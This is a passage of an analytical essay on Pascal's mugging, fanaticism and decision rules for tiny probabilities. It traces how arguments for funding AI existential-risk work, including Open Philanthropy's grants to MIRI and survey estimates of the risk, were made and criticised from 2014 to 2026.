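These are the only three options, because if a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a long enough series of trades will bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. Transitivity then makes the last ticket better than the first. The argument does not depend on the particular numbers, and it applies to lives saved as well as to years of life.

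Anyone who adopts "don't be moved by tiny probabilities" as a general principle has to say which of the devil's trades to refuse, and why. Critics who made the Pascal's mugging charge often treated the principle as common sense that needed no defence.

### What each answer costs

Refusing a small chance of a vast benefit is harder to defend than it seems. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer can alter it to save 10,000, but in 1% of the cases where it switches on it will save only 999. She keeps making changes of this kind, each of which multiplies the usual number saved by ten and lowers the number saved in the bad 1% of cases by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change was clearly good, but a timid theory implies that, in some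 case like this, no number of lives could justify the fall from 10% to 9.9%.

Small probabilities can also determine what is recommended by timid theories, which put a limit on value, as some readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post proposed. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was good too. If they are right, the total value of the world is already close to the limit, so a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. But if the records are forged and the past was terrible, the world is far from the limit and even a small benefit counts for a lot. A timid theory can therefore recommend helping a few people if the records are forged over helping everyone if they are true, even though forgery is very unlikely.

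Fanaticism has different problems. Given any certain payoff, a fanatic would prefer a one-half chance of some larger payoff, then prefer to that a one-quarter chance of a still larger one, and so on. These payoffs can be combined into a gamble that the fanatic prefers to every prize it can pay, which is very strange. A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but keep using their resources to look for it instead of building a utopia. Yudkowsky had designed his puzzle to avoid infinities, but this argument leads from the finite version back to Pascal's original wager.

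Beckstead and Thomas call all three answers unpalatable and do not choose between them. They add that even a person who doubts fanaticism may be unable to avoid it. If she handles uncertainty about ethics by maximising expected utility, giving any weight to a fanatical theory makes her own preferences fanatical. They regard this partly as a reason to doubt that method.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

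Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, went further and argued that fanaticism is correct. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and save a life, or on research into computers made of positronium, a short-lived pairing of an electron with its antiparticle. The research will almost certainly fail, but success might allow valuable lives to continue indefinitely. He argues that the research is the better choice if the possible benefit is large enough.

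He argues mainly from the consequences of disagreeing. Like Beckstead and Thomas, he says that people who disagree have to turn down attractive trades. They must also either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between them. Their choices can depend on events they cannot affect. For example, a donor who puts a limit on the total value of history might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between bed nets and research. People who disagree will also sometimes rank two options one way while knowing that learning more would reverse their ranking, whatever they learned.

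Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, finds a different argument for fanaticism the most compelling, although it does not convince him. In a simplified version, a disease threatens a thousand cities of a million people each. A doctor can draw one city by lot and save it for certain, or take a one in a thousand chance of saving all of them. Everyone has the same one in a thousand chance of survival either way. If the options are equally good for each person, it seems they must be equally good overall. Saving a million people for certain is better than saving some other group of a thousand for certain, so a one in a thousand chance of saving a billion is also better than saving that thousand. With a trillion cities, the same reasoning works for a chance of one in a trillion.

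Tarsney answers that it can be reasonable to care about how people's fates go together. He imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years and that humanity can build only one of two starships. Each ship works only if a different theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. One theory implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and the other implies that humanity is alone. The choice of ship doesn't affect any individual's chances, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the one that works if humanity is alone, because intelligent life will then probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true. A doctor could likewise refuse a gamble that leaves a 99.9% chance of everyone dying.

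As Bottomley and Williamson (2024) point out in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, an opponent of the argument from the devil's trades can also simply deny that a slight extra risk is always worth taking for a large enough gain. This position is consistent, but it means accepting the odd results described above.

Tarsney also uses the gamble that is better than any of its possible prizes to make a practical argument against fanatics. Whatever prize a fanatic wins in such a gamble, once she sees it she will want to exchange it for a ticket in a new gamble of the same kind, even one with slightly worse prizes. She is therefore certain to end up with a worse gamble than one she could have chosen at the start. Tarsney considers this a strong objection, but it applies only to gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, which no charity offers.

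He concludes that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes to long odds. It is irrational to be a fanatic without limit, but people may rationally act like fanatics in any finite set of choices, and they may also limit how much any outcome counts. If he is right, a donor who gives because of a tiny chance of saving the galaxies need not be committing a fallacy, and a donor who declines need not be irrational either. The people who told Karnofsky "if there's even a chance" could not then claim that the arithmetic made it irrational for him to disagree.

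### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A more direct way to dismiss the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith, in 2014, and Bradley Monton, in 2019, revived it.

A rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold gives different results depending on how someone describes the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and a chemical plant has 1,000 valves, each with a one in 100,000 chance of failing this year and causing a fatal explosion. The total risk is about 1%, so an owner who lists "an explosion" as a single outcome has to deal with it. If he lists the valves separately, every risk is below the threshold, so he can ignore them all and call the plant safe. Someone can use this method to ignore any large risk by dividing it finely enough.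 Beckstead and Thomas point out that even "ten more years of happy life" covers countless slightly different lives, each very improbable.

They suggest a better version, which they call tail discounting. It orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing up the outcomes makes no difference, because the thousand explosions sit together at the bad end and still add up to 1%. But the threshold produces strange choices. A chance just above it of creating one good life beats a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ such lives, even if the two chances differ by a few trillionths of a percent.

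Tarsney explains that tail discounting also fails to rule out most gifts to existential risk charities. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction this century, and a donation lowers this by one in a trillion. Extinction and survival are both far too likely to ignore, and the rule still counts tiny changes in their probabilities. Someone who follows it would therefore ignore the stranger who claims magic powers but could still have reason to donate.

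A critic could extend the rule to small changes, and hold that saving one more life for certain is always better than avoiding a one in a thousand chance of a loss, however great. Suppose one ball will be drawn from 1,000 numbered balls, and each would save 1,000 people if drawn. Someone offers to add one life to every ball and take 1,000 lives off ball number one. The critic accepts, because the gain is certain and the chance of the loss is only one in a thousand. He then makes her the same offer for each of the other balls in turn, and she accepts each time. Every ball has now gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so she is back where she started after 1,000 steps that she considered improvements.

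Tarsney proves that any rule of this general kind leads to such circles, as long as every outcome can be improved. Lowering the threshold makes the circle longer and therefore harder to exploit, but does not remove it.

Rethink Priorities, in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, instead bases the threshold for ignoring small probabilities on evidence. Our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one very small probability from another, or from zero, and there can then be good reasons to round down. This argument is close to what Karnofsky meant by Pascal's mugging, and it applies to a one-in-10¹⁵ chance built from guesses. It gives critics a more defensible version of the charge, but they have to argue it case by case.

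### The mugger and the long-term donor

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a doctoral student in philosophy, asked whether refusing the mugger means refusing existential risk charities. His series of posts *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018) compared two people who ask for five dollars. One says he comes from another dimension, where 10^10^10^10 lives are in danger. The other works to prevent human extinction and says that the donation has only a tiny chance of making the difference, but would save 10⁴⁰ lives if it did. Both arguments multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives, so it seems that anyone who rejects the first should reject the second.

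Kokotajlo looked for a principle that would do this but found that the candidates also condemn things sensible people do. He wrote that long-term projects "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors", such as wearing a seat belt, voting and making nuclear reactors safer. He considered it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at odds of one in a quadrillion, and just as naive to say that people who work for the distant future are victims of Pascal's mugging.

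If he is right, critics cannot rely on the small probability alone. But the cases he groups together differ in how well their probabilities are grounded. Accident records show how often seat belts save lives, while there is no record of averted extinctions. A critic who objects to ungrounded probabilities, as Karnofsky did, can therefore consistently support wearing seat belts.

One commenter questioned whether the comparison was needed. He wrote that many people who research these problems think their organisations have about a 1% chance of having a large effect overall, which is nothing like a mugging. But the figure comes from people who chose to spend their careers on the work, so it is weak evidence that the probability is 1%.

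Another commenter suggested a way to decide when small odds become too small. If humanity spends $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, that pays for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has an independent one in ten million chance of saving humanity, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. If each grant's chance is one in a trillion, the chance that any of them will is only about one in 100,000. The commenter admitted that the budget was a rather arbitrary yardstick, but it gives a reason to treat the two probabilities differently even though both feel like zero.

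### The risk that remains in later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning for the sake of argument but disputes the numbers. In work published in 2023 and 2024, he argued that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high because they leave out factors such as the risk humanity will still face if it survives this century.

In his book, Tarsney estimates how many future lives a dollar spent on reducing extinction risk would save. A group of forecasters with strong records put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at about 1%. Tarsney assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology, and he takes a published estimate that $250 billion of safety measures would remove at least 1% of that part. The programme would therefore lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000, or about 4 in 10¹⁷ per dollar. If ten billion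 people live in every century for the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives, so each dollar would save about four of them in expectation.

This is half of Salamon's figure, but the reasoning is different. The total probability is one in 100,000, far below her 7% and below the one in 2,000 that Yudkowsky promised to disown, and almost all the value comes from people who do not yet exist.

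The figure of 10¹⁷ lives is based on the assumption that humanity, if it survives this century, will last another ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century would have to be below about one in 14 million. If the risk in each later century is r, humanity can expect to survive only (1 − r)/r of them. The table changes only the number of later centuries and keeps Tarsney's other numbers.

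| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected further centuries | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10 million | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about $2,500 |
| 1% | 99 | about $25,000 |
| 10% | 9 | about $280,000 |

At GiveWell's figure of $4,100 per life saved, bed nets are the better choice once the later risk exceeds about one in 600 per century. Someone who thinks humanity is in permanent danger has less reason to pay to reduce that danger for one century, because humanity would probably die out in a later one anyway. Thorstad and other critics also doubt that the future population will come anywhere near the maximum the Earth or the galaxy could support, and a smaller population would further raise the cost per life saved.

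The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which wiser institutions and settlements on other planets will make extinction very unlikely. Tarsney thinks it overconfident to give this idea a probability below 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of the full 10¹⁷ lives is still 10¹⁴ expected lives, which lowers the cost to $250 per life. He adds that a chance of one in a billion billion would be enough if the possible future includes Bostrom's vast populations of digital minds.

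This reply preserves the estimate by making it more like the argument that the critics complained about. The 0.1% comes from a reluctance to go lower, not from evidence that the danger will pass. One critic has called this kind of move the "nontrivial probability gambit". Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had agreed in 2014 that setting such a minimum was a mistake. Some arguments support a time of perils, so the 0.1% is not pure invention, but the result depends heavily on that figure.

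If Thorstad is right, a donor who relies on such an estimate has miscalculated, but has not necessarily mishandled small probabilities. His objection hardly affects Salamon's figure, because she counted only people already alive.

### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Tarsney agrees that the expected value of work on existential risk may come mostly from small chances of extreme outcomes. But he argues that even people who reject fanaticism should often choose such work, because we know so little about the rest of the world.

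His argument uses stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly all decision theorists accept. It says that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value that the world might reach, and a better chance of reaching some of them. The total includes everything the donor cannot affect, such as the lives of all the people and animals that have ever existed. Nobody knows how many animals there have been, or whether their lives were good or bad on the whole, so the total is enormously uncertain.

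Suppose the plausible totals for the value in the world span a range equivalent to 10¹⁴ human lives. Saving one person lifts the world above a given level only if it would otherwise fall short by less than one life, which has a chance of roughly one in 10¹⁴. Preventing extinction would lift the world above that level from almost anywhere below it. A long shot at preventing extinction therefore does more to raise the chance of reaching the level if its probability of success is well above one in 10¹⁴. Tarsney shows that this holds for every level if extreme totals are likely enough. The long shot then dominates when its probability exceeds roughly the number of lives the safe option saves divided by the spread of totals.

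Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, about enough to save one life through a health charity. On his most cautious numbers, the same money has a 1.4 in 10¹⁵ chance of securing a vast and flourishing future, which is below the threshold in this example. On a more optimistic published estimate of the cost of reducing risk, the chance is 3.5 in 10¹², well above the threshold. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour spending the money on reducing risk.

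If so, a one-in-a-trillion chance can be a good reason to donate, even for someone who would never pay a mugger. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 2,500 and fall on opposite sides of the line, so the donor still needs to know how they were reached. The calculation also assumes that the work does not make extinction more likely, which was one of Karnofsky's main worries about the Singularity Institute. And it makes the choice depend on how uncertain people are about the happiness of long-dead animals, which is uncomfortably similar to the dependence on ancient Egypt that Wilkinson criticized in his opponents' views.

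Unlike maximising expected value, stochastic dominance does not require acting on a chance below the threshold, however many future lives depend on it. With a large enough future at stake, maximising expected value might require a person to wear protective equipment to work every day because of the minute chance that they are carrying a new germ that could wipe out humanity. The threshold also applies to the stranger in Yudkowsky's puzzle. Five dollars buys about 0.0014 of a life from a health charity, so with a spread of 10¹⁴ lives, his story would need a probability of more than about one in 10¹⁷ for stochastic dominance to require paying him. A story that takes 100 bits to specify starts at less than one in 10³⁰, which is too low however many victims he claims.

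## How AI risk appeals and the charge against them changed, 2014 to 2026

In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews brought the charge of Pascal's mugging to a wide audience with an article on the news site Vox. He had just attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. It was held at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August, according to NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), which reprinted the article's opening.

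### The Vox article and Bostrom's figures

Matthews knew effective altruism mostly as a movement that paid for bed nets and campaigned against cages for hens, but most people he met at the conference wanted to talk about AI. According to *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021), when Matthews raised doubts, people commonly replied that even "a very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI outweighed global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews answered that the same reasoning would oblige everyone to give $10 to a wizard who offered to prevent extinction with a spell. He called this Pascal's mugging, in the loose sense.

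The number came from Bostrom. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, reproduces the passage in which Matthews explained it. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, if people learn to travel between stars and run human minds on computers. He gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and imagined an action that lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He valued that action at 10²⁰ lives.

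The multiplication actually gives a larger answer. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰, so the expected value is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's figure was therefore ten billion times too low, and correcting it does not change his argument. An error of that size in GiveWell's work would raise the cost of saving a life with bed nets from $4,100 to $41 trillion. If such a large error in one input doesn't affect a calculation's conclusion, the other inputs probably don't affect it much either.

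Matthews's main complaint was that the probabilities were "literally just made up". He wrote that nobody could say whether giving $1,000 to MIRI would lower the risk by about one part in 10¹⁷ or by an amount dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. The larger reduction would save 10³⁵ expected lives, while the smaller one would save much less than one.

### The replies of 2015

Alexander read the smaller probability as 10⁻⁶⁶ and argued that nobody should ever use such a number. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the probability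 Matthews had suggested for a donation to MIRI.

This is a good answer to people who add zeros to an estimate until the calculation gives the result they want. But a donation's net effect on the probability of catastrophe can be far smaller than the probability of any event it might cause, because the donation may be almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one.

Alexander also wrote that the AI risk movement "neither depends on" the argument from tiny probabilities "nor uses it very often", but he then defended the argument. He said that readers would have to stretch their credulity to find numbers at which Bostrom's version fails, and he was right. Spending $1,000 on bed nets saves about a quarter of a life. With 10⁵² lives at stake, MIRI would need only a chance greater than about 2 in 10⁵³ of saving them to do more good with the same money, and any functioning organisation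 would pass that test. Karnofsky had objected in 2010 to arguments that reach the same conclusion whatever the charity is like, and this is clearly one of them. Alexander did not fully follow the argument in his own giving. He gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk charities and called this "a sanity-preserving exception" that he could not justify.

Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, took the other line of defence. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had coined the name "Pascal's mugging" and that MIRI had rejected the argument years before. Matthews had raised several doubts, such as whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey thought that none brought the chance of useful safety research below one in a hundred, and that someone who is merely uncertain should guess nearer 50%.

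That last step is too generous, because a person who gives each of ten independent claims a 50% chance should give all ten together about one chance in a thousand. Carey did better when a commenter asked him for separate evidence that AI would become much smarter than people, that this would be bad, and that anyone could change the outcome. He had arguments for the danger. He said it was harder to show that anyone could change the outcome, listed some theoretical papers, donations, a popular book and meetings with governments, and conceded that none of these yet showed the path to a friendly AI.

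Another conference attendee defended Matthews's reporting in the same discussion. The attendee noted that Matthews had attributed the argument to people at the event, not to MIRI, and said they had heard people there use it too. Carey replied that if the argument annoyed even people at that conference, its users should probably stop. So supporters were still using the argument with journalists four years after Yudkowsky told his colleagues to drop it.

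### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky was by then preparing to fund the field. The same month, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) set out the early findings of its grant-making project, Open Philanthropy. GiveWell considered the risks plausible and concluded that extreme uncertainty about them, "when combined with plausibility and extremely large potential stakes", favoured preparing for them.

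A critic could call that sentence a case of Pascal's mugging, but its requirement of plausibility matters, and GiveWell had tried to test it. Its staff wrote to senior computer scientists, attended a conference on the subject and looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They found the ones they read largely unconvincing.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met argued from an "infinitesimal chance of success", and that for some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. But he gave the most weight in those years to the fact that no impressive expert endorsed MIRI's ideas. He assumed that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to write down.

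After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and gradually concluded that the objections did not exist. Many researchers weren't interested, or feared looking unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky thought its message was close to MIRI's and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and the critics said little that Karnofsky found compelling. Karnofsky came to believe that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

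Karnofsky stopped treating the experts' silence as evidence that the case was weak, but he did not adopt a new view of small probabilities. The change gave him a sound reason to raise a low estimate, but it did not establish how much to raise it.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued for making AI a priority and put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more. By "transformative" he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He held the 10% figure with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He wrote that Open Philanthropy worked "in an expected-value framework" and was interested in unlikely events with large effects. He did not think a catastrophic accident was highly likely overall, and he gave no figure for the chance that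 grants would prevent one.

The missing factors can greatly reduce the total probability. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, that it then has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that a large grant programme has a 2% chance of preventing this. The programme then has a one in 10,000 chance of averting extinction, a fifth of the probability at which Yudkowsky had promised to disown a calculation. Among seven billion people, it would still save 700,000 expected lives, the same number as $2.9 billion spent on bed nets. Karnofsky's reasoning therefore used modest, perhaps rather small, probabilities, but it didn't need a galactic future to make the expected benefit large.

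He also did not act as if the stakes settled the matter. His team requested conversations with 35 AI researchers, seeking out sceptics in particular, and held 25. He listed his reservations, including that the work might be futile or harmful and that his advisers might be an "echo chamber", and promised a formal review in about a year.

### The grants to MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Its staff gave considerable weight to evidence about the organisation. Several people from the earlier argument took part in the decision. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei were among the four technical advisers who assessed MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight academics as reviewers.

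MIRI submitted five pieces of recent work. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's chosen problems would be crucial to reducing the risk, and thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

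Open Philanthropy gave the smaller sum partly because its own assessment might be wrong. If MIRI's research was better than it looked, there could be "great value" in supporting it, and few others would. That reasoning does rely on a chance of a large benefit. But Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with two things it could observe: describing the problem of AI goals early and in detail, and drawing capable people into the field.

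The sums then grew. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains a grant of $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical on balance, but it thought there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

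Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). In 2020 it recommended $7,703,750, an amount it set by combining the judgements of a committee. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget for the next two years. The four grants totalled about $14.6 million.

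Karnofsky had asked in 2011 for achievements that outsiders could recognise, and the 2017 review was one. It was good evidence that MIRI's staff could do impressive mathematics, but much weaker evidence that the mathematics would make an AI safe. The word "nontrivial" does little to settle that second question. Still, a funder that reads the papers, consults academics and turns down the larger grant is considering more than the size of the future.

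### What MIRI and its supporters argued by 2026

Matthews withdrew his article in April 2026. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". Much like Karnofsky, he had taken the silence of mainstream institutions as a sign that AI was not a big deal, but he now thought those institutions were poor at predicting the future. He named people he had met at the conference who had gone on to do influential work, including Chris Olah, who helped create the study of what goes on inside AI systems and co-founded Anthropic.

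By then Matthews worked for the renamed Open Philanthropy, so he was not a neutral judge. In his retraction, he said he had been wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, but he did not say that a minuscule chance of reducing the risk outweighs global poverty. The conference-goers' argument is no stronger because AI turned out to be important. Events would have supported them if they had said that AI had a good chance of transforming the world within a few decades.

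MIRI's leaders were making that kind of argument by the middle of the 2020s. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that describes far more than a small risk. In the podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Clearer Thinking, 2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, started from what the leading companies say they are trying to build. He described it as a system better than any person at every mental task, and said its lead over people would be more like a person's lead over a mouse than Einstein's over the average human. When the host asked whether the companies' talk of danger was just marketing, Bourgon answered that their leaders had expressed these worries before they ran the companies, and that extinction was a strange thing to advertise to investors.

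The institute's appeals of 2010 and 2011 had also suggested that smarter-than-human AI was coming, but their evidence was a quiz-show computer and seven papers. Bourgon could point to companies with very large budgets and the stated aim of building it. The proposed remedy had also changed. Donors in 2011 were paying for research that might lead to a Friendly AI, while Bourgon's interview was about political measures, such as tracking computer chips, inspecting data centres and reaching an agreement between the United States and China.

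A donor can't work out what a donation achieves from a high estimate of the danger alone. If someone thinks that extinction is 90% likely without an international agreement, and that MIRI's work has one chance in 100,000 of being the reason governments make one, then the chance that MIRI's work prevents extinction is slightly less than one in 100,000. A supporter who gives on those odds because the future could be so large is relying on the argument that Matthews heard in 2015. They would not be relying on it if they thought MIRI's chance was 1%.

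### Counting only people now alive

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that more than 2,500 surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI outlets gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, depending on how the question was worded. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* reports lower estimates, from a forecasting tournament, for extinction caused by AI before 2100. The 80 specialists in the tournament put the risk at 3%, and the 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records on ordinary predictions, put it at 0.38%.

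These estimates can be compared with bed nets without counting future generations. By GiveWell's figure for the Congo, $1 billion spent on nets saves about 244,000 lives. To save as many of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation, $1 billion spent on safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one chance in 33,000.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
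|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 30 million | 0.8% |
| 3% (tournament specialists) | 240 million | 0.1% |
| 5% (AI researchers, lower median) | 400 million | 0.06% |
| 10% (AI researchers, higher median) | 800 million | 0.03% |

Even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is far too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging. The last column is harder to estimate, because neither survey asked how much of the risk $1 billion could remove. Many people would guess that it could remove 0.8%, but someone who fears that safety work speeds up AI might think the spending would increase the risk.

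Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk if it cares only about people alive today. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Jones noted that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of annual output under his central assumptions and at least 1% in most of the cases he tried. He credited Carl Shulman and a co-author with the general point that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk without giving any weight to future generations.

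The $100,000 is simple arithmetic once someone accepts the 1% risk. The spending levels also depend on how much risk the money removes, which Jones had to guess. He assumed that half of the 1% risk is removable and that a whole year's national output would remove half of that, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person and costs $85,000. In his model, the first dollars remove more risk than later ones, but even they return only about 40 cents each. His much more favourable result seems to arise because the draft counts the cost of ten years of spending as if it were one year's.

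The argument still works if safety spending is more effective than Jones assumed. Spending one per cent of output a year for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, and would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,200. Governments ordinarily act on probabilities of that size. The case then depends on whether such a programme would lower the risk that much, a question Salamon had answered with guesses in 2009.

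### Estimates of a safety career

Individuals were still making their own calculations in 2026. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) compared a career in the field with starting a business and donating the profits. Hazem posted the estimate on 8 April and added a correction on 18 May. He had attributed a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member told him the group's 2022 figure was 25%. He had also cited a January 2026 forecast from the group that did not exist. He had used the AI model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked the number.

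The correct figure is 33 times higher, so the mistake made safety work look worse. Hazem left the article unchanged, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Unlike Salamon's guesses, errors like this can at least be corrected, because Hazem had named a source whose members could object.

*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an estimate similar to Salamon's, gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting a disaster and divided this by the number of researchers. A comment on it pointed out that this used the average contribution to value one more, a flaw that Salamon's calculation shared. 500 people probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have, so an additional researcher probably adds less than the average. If, say, 500 would have an 8% chance, then the average researcher in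 a field of 1,000 contributes one chance in 10,000, while each of the last 500 adds only one in 25,000.

### High probabilities without good grounds

As the published estimates rose, critics objected to them for a different reason. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. This objection applies to a 10% estimate as much as to one in a billion. It is close to Karnofsky's earlier worry about ungrounded numbers, but he had called an argument a mugging only when the event also seemed very unlikely. Someone who believes in a 10% risk for bad reasons has misjudged the evidence, not been misled by the size of the stakes.

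The gap between the surveys supports the critics. The AI researchers' higher median is 26 times the superforecasters' figure, and differences in the questions' wording can hardly explain all of that gap. The tournament's two groups answered the same question after discussing it together, and their answers still differed by a factor of nearly eight.

One reply is that people have to decide anyway. When a commenter told Carey in 2015 that predictions of human-level AI had a terrible record, he agreed that they were unreliable but said there was "not much better". This is reasonable, but the lack of a better estimate does not make a poor one good. Someone who has to act on a poor estimate can still prefer measures that would be useful over a wide range of risks, as Karnofsky did when he chose to fund the training of researchers.

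Matthews's stronger reply was that some of the people who worried about AI early have since forecast its progress well. He named Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who was one of the readers who had discussed Salamon's figure in 2011. Their predictions at the end of 2024 for the following year were very accurate, except that they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Matthews also cited a 2024 forecast that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026. The actual total was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

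A good record on investment and on what AI systems can do is a reason to listen to these forecasters about how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is less reason to trust them on whether such AI would kill everyone, and even less on whether a particular charity could stop it. The superforecasters also had excellent records, and they gave the lowest estimate of all. Low estimates are open to the same complaint about weak grounds, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate 0.38% or zero.
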